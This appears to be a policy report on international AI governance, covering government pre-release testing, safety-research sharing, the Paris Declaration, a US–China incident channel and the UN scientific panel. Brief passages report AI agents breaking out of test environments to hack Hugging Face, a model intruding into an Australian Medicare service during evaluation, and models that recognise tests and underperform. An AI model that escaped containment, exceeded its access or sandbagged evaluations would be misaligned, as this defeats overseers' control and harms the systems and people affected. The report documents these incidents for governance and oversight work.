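Testing by native speakers is a better thing to sell because developers need it for every new model. A brief by the UN's scientific panel, summarised in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, found large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. In some of them, users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily. An attacker anywhere could exploit such a weakness, so developers have a reason to pay for these tests even where they have few customers.

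Market access gives leverage mainly to large countries. In November 2025 OpenAI gave users in India a free year of one of its paid plans. It would have been very unlikely to do the same for a country of two million people. Small states could negotiate as a bloc, although a bloc of poor countries would still offer little immediate revenue.

Data centre sites look more promising for countries with spare electricity. A 100-megawatt data centre might hold about 50,000 leading chips, at two kilowatts each including cooling. If the host reserved 10% of the capacity, as WHO does with vaccine, it would have 5,000 chips, nearly 80 times as many as the hospitals needed. It could run an open-weight model on them even if a foreign government cut off access to the hosted one. The host's bargaining position also gets stronger after construction, because the company can't move the building. But companies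 know this, and before they build they can make countries compete to offer them better terms. A standard regional contract would make that harder. Countries with unreliable power would gain nothing from the contract unless their neighbours shared the capacity.

Washington and Beijing value other countries' votes in international bodies, but companies have little use for them. Developing countries were calling for more influence over AI rules in September 2026 (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026). A government could trade its support for a promise of subsidised access, but the promise may last only as long as the diplomatic interest behind it.

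An AI contract would also need an equivalent of WHO. The flu framework works partly because every company deals with one organisation, which controls the supply of samples and offers every company the same list of options. No organisation has similar control over data, markets or sites. The proposed UN fund could collect payments, but it would have nothing to withhold from a company that refused to pay.

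### Dependence or delay

Critics of these programmes argue that access deepens dependence. Dennis and colleagues accept that a country that has planned around foreign AI may end up worse off than before if the supplier withdraws it. The terms of access can increase dependence, for example by forbidding the recipient to develop a competing model or by tying the recipient to one company's cloud. The American packages carry a particular risk because one government could interrupt every layer at once. After the June 2026 ban, an industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* expected foreign customers to find it harder to commit to American AI.

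The reply is that waiting for a domestic model costs more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foreign AI would add 0.5% to a country's output each year and that a domestic alternative is five years away. Waiting would cost 2.5% of a year's output. If there were a 30% chance that the supplier would cut off the service at the end of those five years, accepting the foreign service would be worse than waiting only if the cut-off cost more than about 8.3% of a year's output. Losing a chatbot would not do that much damage, but losing the system that runs the country's banks, hospitals and tax office might.

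For most poor countries, the case for waiting for a domestic frontier model is weak, because one may never arrive. According to the scientific panel's brief, countries can also benefit from AI without such a model, and narrower tools have already delivered documented benefits in health and agriculture. A country can use foreign models now and limit the damage if access is cut off by keeping its records portable and an open-weight model ready as a substitute. It would also need engineers who can make the switch, and they are the people most likely to get job offers abroad.

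## Shared testing and incident warnings

A country that relies on foreign AI models also relies on foreign judgements about whether they are safe. Few governments can test a frontier model before its release, and those that can need the developer's consent. Test results and accident warnings are much easier to share than models, and a supplier usually loses little by passing them on, so even rivals that would never exchange model weights might exchange this information.

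### How governments test models before release

Britain launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. The British institute has its own arrangements with developers, but neither institute can stop a release.

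A test generally works like this:

1. The developer opens accounts for the testers on its own servers, usually for a version close to the one it plans to release. The weights stay with the developer. For some tests it also supplies a version with weaker safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it could do.
2. Both sides accept secrecy. The testers keep the unreleased product confidential. They also withhold some of their questions, since a developer could train a model on them and a few would be useful to someone building a weapon.
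3. The testers question the model, set it practical tasks such as breaking into a practice network, and try to get round its safeguards. They have often had only a few days or weeks.
4. The developer receives the findings and decides what to fix. The institute may publish a summary after release.

The two institutes first tested models together in late 2024. They examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, looking mainly at biology, hacking and software development. o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking exercises (45%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). A gap of four exercises is weak evidence of a real difference. The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

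Testers have been more useful for finding flaws to fix. In 2025 CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let a skilled attacker take control of that computer, and CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day.

A developer's own government can still ban a model that has tested well. American and British testers had both examined Anthropic's Fable 5 before the June 2026 ban. For testing to reassure allies, the agreements will have to specify who can overrule the testers and on what grounds.

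### The 30-day window

The executive order of 2 June 2026 allows federal agencies up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, but developers may offer less time or refuse. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) objects that the government only encourages companies to take part and has little capacity for independent testing and monitoring.

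Thirty days is long enough to run thousands of automated tasks, but probably too short for a careful trial of whether a model helps untrained people with laboratory work, since participants would need weeks to learn and practise. Agencies could run such trials on an earlier version of the model and use the thirty days to check what has changed.

If the best Chinese open-weight model is only three months behind, a developer that held back a finished model for the full 30 days would also lose about a third of its lead. Most developers would lose much less, because government testers can work while the company completes its own checks. A government without a testing institute gains little directly from the window, because it learns only what the developer or the US government chooses to publish.

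### The network of testing institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the network's work more accurately and omits the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from theirs.

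| Joint exercise | What members tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, invented facts and several languages | Small differences in method changed the scores |
| Early 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, with over 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks | Safety behaviour varied by language, and AI graders needed human checks |
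| July 2025 | AI agents, both open and closed, on fraud, leaks of private data and hacking | The members used it mainly to find out how to run such tests |

These exercises matter because two institutes can't rely on each other's results until they know why their scores differ. If each tests the same model on its own random sample of 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 40%, the standard error of each score is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the scores is √2 times as large, or 6.9 points, so chance alone will produce a gap of about 14 points or more in one comparison out of twenty. With 2,500 tasks each, that margin falls below 3 points. A wider gap would then suggest that the institutes had done something differently, such as allowing the model more time or marking its answers more strictly.

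Members of the network share methods and results but not models. In the first two exercises, they used models that anyone could download. Access before release depends on each institute's own agreements with developers, and an institute can pass on only what those agreements allow. But the exercise in ten languages let smaller members contribute language expertise that the large institutes could not easily supply. For example, Kenya is a member, and Kiswahili was one of the languages.

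### Which safety research could rivals share?

Safety research can help a competitor. Human feedback, for example, makes a model safer and also makes it more useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identified four risks that a government should consider before working with a rival:

- the research may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere;
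- it may help the rival more than it helps the government itself;
- it may reveal sensitive information;
- it may give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be especially suitable for cooperation. They did not try to measure the benefits of each kind of research, so a low-risk topic could also have little benefit. The following table uses their four risks to rate five kinds of work. The ratings are rough judgements.

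| Work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common form for reporting incidents | No | No | Little | No |
| Ways to verify what chips are running | Little | Little | Some, about hardware | Some, if one side builds the tool |
| Tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons | Little | Little | A great deal | Little |
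| Training methods that make models follow instructions | Yes | Yes | Some | Little |
| Jointly written testing software | Little | Little | Some | Yes |

Sharing that is both low-risk and valuable has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised person from setting off a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without exposing how the weapons worked, and the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them too. An AI equivalent might be a reliable way to stop a model from copying itself without permission.

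American and Chinese scientists already cooperate on AI safety more than their governments do. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of these papers have no foreign co-author. By the end of 2024, the two governments had held one dedicated meeting on AI, in Geneva in May, and had agreed in November to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control.

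### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union went much further in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions. They had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty had still not come into force, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to catch a violation.

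The two governments also disagreed about how to measure the explosions. Washington preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower a cable into a hole near the explosive. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortens. Moscow preferred seismometers, which record the tremor from a distance without anyone entering a test site.

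Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Both teams took readings close to the blast at each site, and both countries recorded the tremors at their own seismic stations. They also exchanged data on earlier tests to calibrate the seismometers.

In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that allowed both kinds of measurement for larger explosions. The treaty came into force that December, 16 years after its signature but only 27 months after the second explosion. The experiment may have removed the last obstacle, but relations had also improved greatly by then, and that may have mattered more.

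An AI version could start with one American and one Chinese open-weight model. Each government's testers would run both sides' tests on both models, then compare the results. Neither side would expose secret weights. The technical working group that Loke and Casper propose could organise the exercise.

The comparison is imperfect because an explosion has a single yield, while the abilities that testers find in a model depend on how hard they try to draw them out. A tester who wants a low score can try less hard, which is a good reason for both sides to test both models. AI's speed of progress is also a problem. At the recent pace, the length of the tasks it can complete would grow between about 15 and 110 times in 27 months.

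### The Paris Declaration

Nine heads of state or government and the chief executives of nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains three main commitments.

The first commitment is to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could include test methods and results. The second concerns responsibility. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. The third is to share information about serious incidents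 and develop early warning systems. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The declaration's state signatories are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Neither the United States nor China signed, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Only four of the testing network's ten founding members signed. However, OpenAI and Anthropic make some of the most capable models, so the declaration covers more of the frontier than one would expect from the states that signed.

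The declaration builds on several earlier efforts, including the Seoul summit's safety commitments, a Security Council meeting on AI in September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The signatories do not explain who issued that call or what its demands are, so citing it adds no duty that anyone could check.

Much of the declaration's wording leaves room for inaction. Developers will support independent testing "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which might mean doing what they already do. On warnings, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they set no deadlines and name no organisation to keep the repository. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue agreed goals separately, from collaboration, in which they work together. The declaration so far amounts to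 coordination. The repository would be the easiest part to make collaborative, and outsiders could easily check whether it existed.

### The US–China channel

The United States and China, the two countries missing from Paris, have been working on their own arrangement. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and President Xi visited Washington in September. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and planned a fourth meeting in Miami in mid-December.

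Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Chinese and US officials discussed AI alongside trade just before the Washington summit. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical announcements. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese government expected it "in" November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement still called it AI.

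The summit also produced a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The memorandum might matter as much for AI as the channel does if one side's automated system makes a mistake at sea or in the air.

Before Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models and that a direct channel would carry alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese commentary account with links to the state broadcaster, went into more detail in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two countries to define grades of risk and agree on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information. It also asked what should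 happen to a country that fails to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that the September talks had been too short to settle specific questions.

The Chinese government still prefers wider arrangements. A reporter asked the foreign ministry in September whether China was moving towards the narrower American approach. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, but that China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026).

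It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as planned for that month. No public account of a session seems to have appeared since.

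The two sides' announcements after Shenzhen were mostly about military AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but nobody has defined a "major" action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

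The leaders still disagreed about rules for AI in general. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. The talks went ahead anyway, which is mildly encouraging because both sides would need this channel most during a dispute.

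### Hotlines and accident reports

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which was working by the end of August. The hotline carried written messages, which gave each side time to translate them and think. On 8 June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area to investigate.

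Unlike the hotline agreement, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident specifies which events must be reported. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening. Governments adopted the convention in September 1986, and it took effect a month later. If an accident could spread significant radioactivity to another country, the state where it happens must immediately inform the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and other details that help those countries protect their people.

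The American and Soviet governments set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987. Staff there send notifications required under arms control agreements, around the clock and in a fixed format. Al-Sayed sees merit in copying this for AI, partly because a standard form would force governments to decide what counts as an incident and who should report it. But the centers share information about missiles and warheads, which governments own, while companies hold most of the information about frontier AI. Al-Sayed therefore considers an AI channel pointless unless governments also regulate the companies.

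| Arrangement | What prompts a message | Who knows the facts | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | A leader's judgement | The government | Partly, through its own intelligence |
| Accident convention (1986) | A release of radioactivity that could affect another country | The plant's operator, under government supervision | Yes, with radiation detectors |
| Risk reduction centres (1987) | Events listed in arms control agreements | The government | Partly, with satellites and inspections |
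| US–China AI channel (2026) | Undecided | Usually a company | Rarely |

The 1986 convention is credible in large part because other countries can detect radiation, so a state that hides an accident will probably be found out. An AI incident, however, may leave no trace abroad, or one that looks like ordinary hacking. The Chinese idea of common risk grades has a precedent in the seven-level scale for nuclear events, which experts introduced in 1990, four years after Chernobyl. That scale mainly helps officials explain accidents to the public, and an AI scale could start with the same limited purpose.

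### One incident, step by step

Such an incident has already affected an ally. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September.

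Suppose a similar model, made by an American company, broke into a server at a provincial health agency in China. A warning would have to pass through these stages:

1. **The company notices.** The model may have made thousands of connections during the exercise, and the company has to find the one that went wrong. This could take an hour or several months.
2. **The company tells Washington.** Federal rules leave this largely to the company. California requires developers to report the gravest incidents within 15 days, but its law is mainly about death, injury and catastrophic risk, and this breach might not qualify. The company's lawyers would also worry about lawsuits.
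3. **Washington decides to tell Beijing.** The intelligence agencies might want to study the flaw that the model exploited, and the diplomats might fear embarrassment before a summit. With no agreed threshold, each has an argument for waiting.
4. **The message reaches someone who can act.** Neither government has named the staff who would run the channel. Even an existing line can go unanswered, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.
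5. **Beijing believes it.** If the agency's staff had found the intrusion first, they would have seen traffic from American servers and could reasonably suspect the NSA. Logs of the model's actions would be the best evidence of an accident, but they might also reveal how the company trains its models.
6. **Both sides respond.** Beijing might ask the company to stop using the model. Washington has no agreed procedure for such a request, and the two governments may disagree about whether the danger is over.

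In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. In this example, the delay at the second stage looks the most dangerous because it leaves Chinese investigators to draw their own conclusions. A domestic rule requiring companies to report any intrusion into a foreign system within, say, 24 hours would shorten that delay, but a better hotline would not.

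The difficulty is different when a government makes the mistake itself. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it. Washington did not depend on a company for the facts, so it could have asked Beijing about the cargo within minutes. But a commander who believed the report would have had a strong reason not to ask, because asking would have warned the ship.

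## A forum for every state: the UN dialogue and scientific panel

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies on AI to serve all 193 member states, far more than the two in the US–China channel for AI incidents or the nine that signed the Paris Declaration. One, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is a group of 40 experts who assess the evidence for the Dialogue.

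### What the resolution created

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), established the Dialogue and the scientific panel and limits both to civilian AI. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside a larger UN event. Two ambassadors, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, chair each session and write a summary. Delegates exchange views but do not draft treaties, so *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) calls the Dialogue a "non-negotiating format".

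The panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must produce one report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add shorter briefs on single topics. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40, and the General Assembly voted on the list. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

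The resolution had passed by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly still approved the list of 40 experts, two of them American, by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

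Neither body received a new budget, so the Secretary-General has to staff both from existing resources, and voluntary donations pay for the rest. The panel's first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, with help from other UN agencies. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments had preferred to draw on a wider group of agencies, partly because UN bodies compete with one another for mandates and money.

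The resolution took up only two of the seven recommendations that the UN's advisory body made in 2024, the panel and the dialogue. It left out the global fund and the small AI office, among others. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which grew out of the team of the Secretary-General's technology envoy in January 2025, does some of the work planned for the AI office. The seven recommendations did not include an agency with powers to inspect and enforce.

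The panel's first term runs until February 2029. The Dialogue's future is less certain, because the resolution calls it annual but schedules only two sessions. It is therefore not quite a standing forum yet. The Assembly may decide at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, whether to continue either body.

### Two days in Geneva

The first session followed six months of consultations that produced the 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Tanner and colleagues add that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly. The governments' choice makes sense because most of them represent countries that do not build frontier models and cannot test them, and computing power and trained staff would help these countries immediately. However, the submissions came from whoever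 chose to write, so they are not a representative sample.

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the scientific panel had an hour on the first morning to present its report. Governments then had only two hours for speeches, or 44 seconds per delegation if all had spoken. In the afternoon, the discussions of two of the four themes, AI's opportunities and the divide between rich and poor countries, ran at the same time, so a one-person delegation could attend only one. The other two themes were safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

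The Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for guaranteed access for developing countries, a pledge on child safety, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. He also called for controls on autonomous weapons, which lie outside the Dialogue's mandate. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

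The only official result was the co-chairs' summary, which came out some time after the session. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise, provided that countries weigh it against the risks and build capacity as well as access;
- gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential;
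- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system;
- nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring everyone together.

Governments seem unlikely to object to any of the four areas. The first two both include capacity-building, the governments' first priority, but none of the four mentions testing frontier models or keeping control of them. The four areas also include no bans. Campaigners had asked the co-chairs to include bans on practices such as social scoring and biometric mass surveillance, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

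No state has to do anything as a result of the session, not even report back to the next one. The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It could be more demanding, because under the resolution the co-chairs must consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. They will not be legally binding, but governments will have to agree on a text.

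Camelli and de Mooij want the process to produce a roadmap with six annexes, including a common framework for evaluating frontier models and another for access to computing power. They argue that fields such as climate change and pandemic preparedness advanced only when governments combined separate initiatives into one agreement. The pandemic example is not very encouraging, since the Pandemic Agreement still lacks its annex.

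### What the panel found

The panel wrote its preliminary report in the three months after its first meeting. Much of the report concerns the gap between what AI can do and what anyone can measure. The best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. But some models can recognise when they are being tested and may underperform, and governments mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to corporate codes, but found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can either act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and risk being too late.

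The report is most useful where effects differ between places. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but patients benefited because a network of clinics already existed to treat them. Between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. Machine translation into the language has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", an error that testers who work only in English would never see.

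The panel also acknowledges that it cannot say with confidence whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth, or how much AI raises the risk of a deliberately created pandemic.

Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies, arguing that doing so would politicise the panel's evidence, and the resolution rules out prescription anyway. United Nations University (2025), which compared similar scientific bodies, also advises against prescription but adds that decision-makers must be able to use the findings directly. The panel's report comes close to a recommendation when it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks with frontier developers, an option that favours the panel's host.

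### The dispute over independence

Two days after the panel presented its report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden questioned the panel's independence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the report names the donors but not how much each gave or on what conditions, and that it includes no declarations of members' interests. They say it presents a "broad consensus" without showing where 40 experts from different fields disagreed. They also object that the panel criticises companies for testing their own models, then relies heavily on evidence from those companies and people close to them. They do not allege that anyone has captured the panel. Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel.

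Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. This makes the demand for disclosure more pressing, because readers of the report cannot tell which findings each of them worked on.

The UN does not appear to have replied directly to the critique, but it had already answered part of it in earlier statements. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, and they promise not to take instructions from any government. Editorial staff answer to the panel on matters of substance. Tucker and colleagues thought it unclear whether governments could filter the findings, but according to the FAQ, they are "not subject to UN review or approval".

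That largely answers the worry about political editing. It does not address money or disclosure, because members declare their interests to the UN and the public cannot check them. Publishing the declarations and the size of each donation would cost almost nothing. The complaint about hidden disagreement is only partly fair, since the report sets out conflicting evidence on jobs and differing productivity forecasts, but it does not explain how the members resolved their own disputes.

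### Lessons from the IPCC

People often compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN organisations founded in 1988. The IPCC also avoids recommending policies, but governments are involved in its work from beginning to end:

1. Governments agree on the outline of a report.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected bureau selects the authors. They assess published research and do none of their own for the report.
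3. Outside experts review the first draft, and experts and governments review the second. The first volume of the assessment completed in 2023 had 234 authors and attracted more than 78,000 comments.
4. The authors draft a short summary for policymakers, and government delegates approve it line by line. The authors are present to make sure that the changes agree with the full report.

A full cycle takes six to seven years, Oweke notes, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Governments can also remove findings they dislike. In 2014 they deleted one summary's figures grouping countries' emissions by income. But approving every line also makes it awkward for a government to dispute the science later.

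The IPCC's effect on policy is difficult to isolate, because nobody can observe what climate policy would have been without it. Its first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate convention of 1992, and many governments adopted net-zero targets after its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2023. The IPCC seems to have persuaded governments that the problem is real without making them willing to pay for a solution. *Global Environmental Assessments* (Mitchell, Clark and colleagues, 2006), a comparative study of such bodies, concluded that an assessment influences those who find it relevant, credible and fair, and that involving people in the process matters as much as the published report.

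A seven-year reporting cycle like the IPCC's would be too slow for AI, because at the recent pace of progress each report would describe systems no longer in use.

Because the panel reports every year, it can correct mistakes quickly and give governments a new text before each Dialogue. The yearly schedule also leaves less time for outside review and tends to favour evidence that is quickly available, which often means developers' own test scores. The panel also has less political backing. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, but richer countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. The panel can therefore publish findings that governments dislike, but no government has committed to accepting them.

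Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise between line-by-line government approval and no government involvement. Working groups would publish a report every six months, and others when needed, first as public drafts. A separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes, so that readers could see governments' objections without the text being delayed. This looks better than either alternative.

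The panel's thematic briefs already help it respond faster, although they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. In July 2026, a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. The panel had published a brief describing the incident by the time the General Assembly opened in September, which is very fast by IPCC standards.

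### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

The same incident was part of the context for the Security Council's meeting on 23 September 2026. France held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister chaired the meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. Australia's prime minister disclosed the OpenAI agent's intrusion into Medicare statistics the same day.

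The Council deals with threats to international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Council acted on that kind of argument in 2004, when it passed resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require states to make their developers test whether their models can help with such weapons.

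The United States and China took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China supports a central role for the UN, as its foreign ministry repeated the same month. Both have vetoes, so the American position alone rules out a resolution for now. China has given up little by supporting the UN so far, because it has not yet been asked in any UN process to restrict a Chinese developer. Its response to a draft containing such a request would be more revealing.

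The meeting was a briefing and created no obligations. But unlike the Dialogue and the panel, the Council can discuss military AI, and it is the only UN body that can bind every member without each one's consent.

### Is universal membership worth having?

Camelli and de Mooij concede that the G7 and other small groups can write technical standards faster, but argue that only the UN can bring together the states that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the people it affects. Without a UN forum, the more than 150 countries that have no major computing hub for AI would have to accept rules made by those that do. Some participants in a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw the Geneva session as the first real opportunity for governments of developing countries to influence global AI governance.

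Wider membership can also improve the rules. The panel's report gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa, which might use mobile money and a local language. Safeguards designed for English speakers with bank cards could easily miss it, and an official from Nairobi would be more likely than one from Washington to point this out.

The argument against a forum for every state is that it produces only talk, and the record so far supports this. At the General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, but no state took on a binding duty as a result. Participants in the July discussion had expected little from that Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific.

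Part of the problem is the number of countries that must agree. Suppose each government independently has a 99% chance of accepting a clause. All nine state signatories of the Paris Declaration would accept it 91% of the time, but all 193 UN members would do so only 14% of the time. Real governments negotiate in blocs and trade concessions, so the odds are better, but drafters still have a strong reason to remove anything that one country might reject. The Assembly can vote instead, as it did when it outvoted the United States 117 to 2 over the panel, but it cannot make American companies follow a rule that the US government has rejected.

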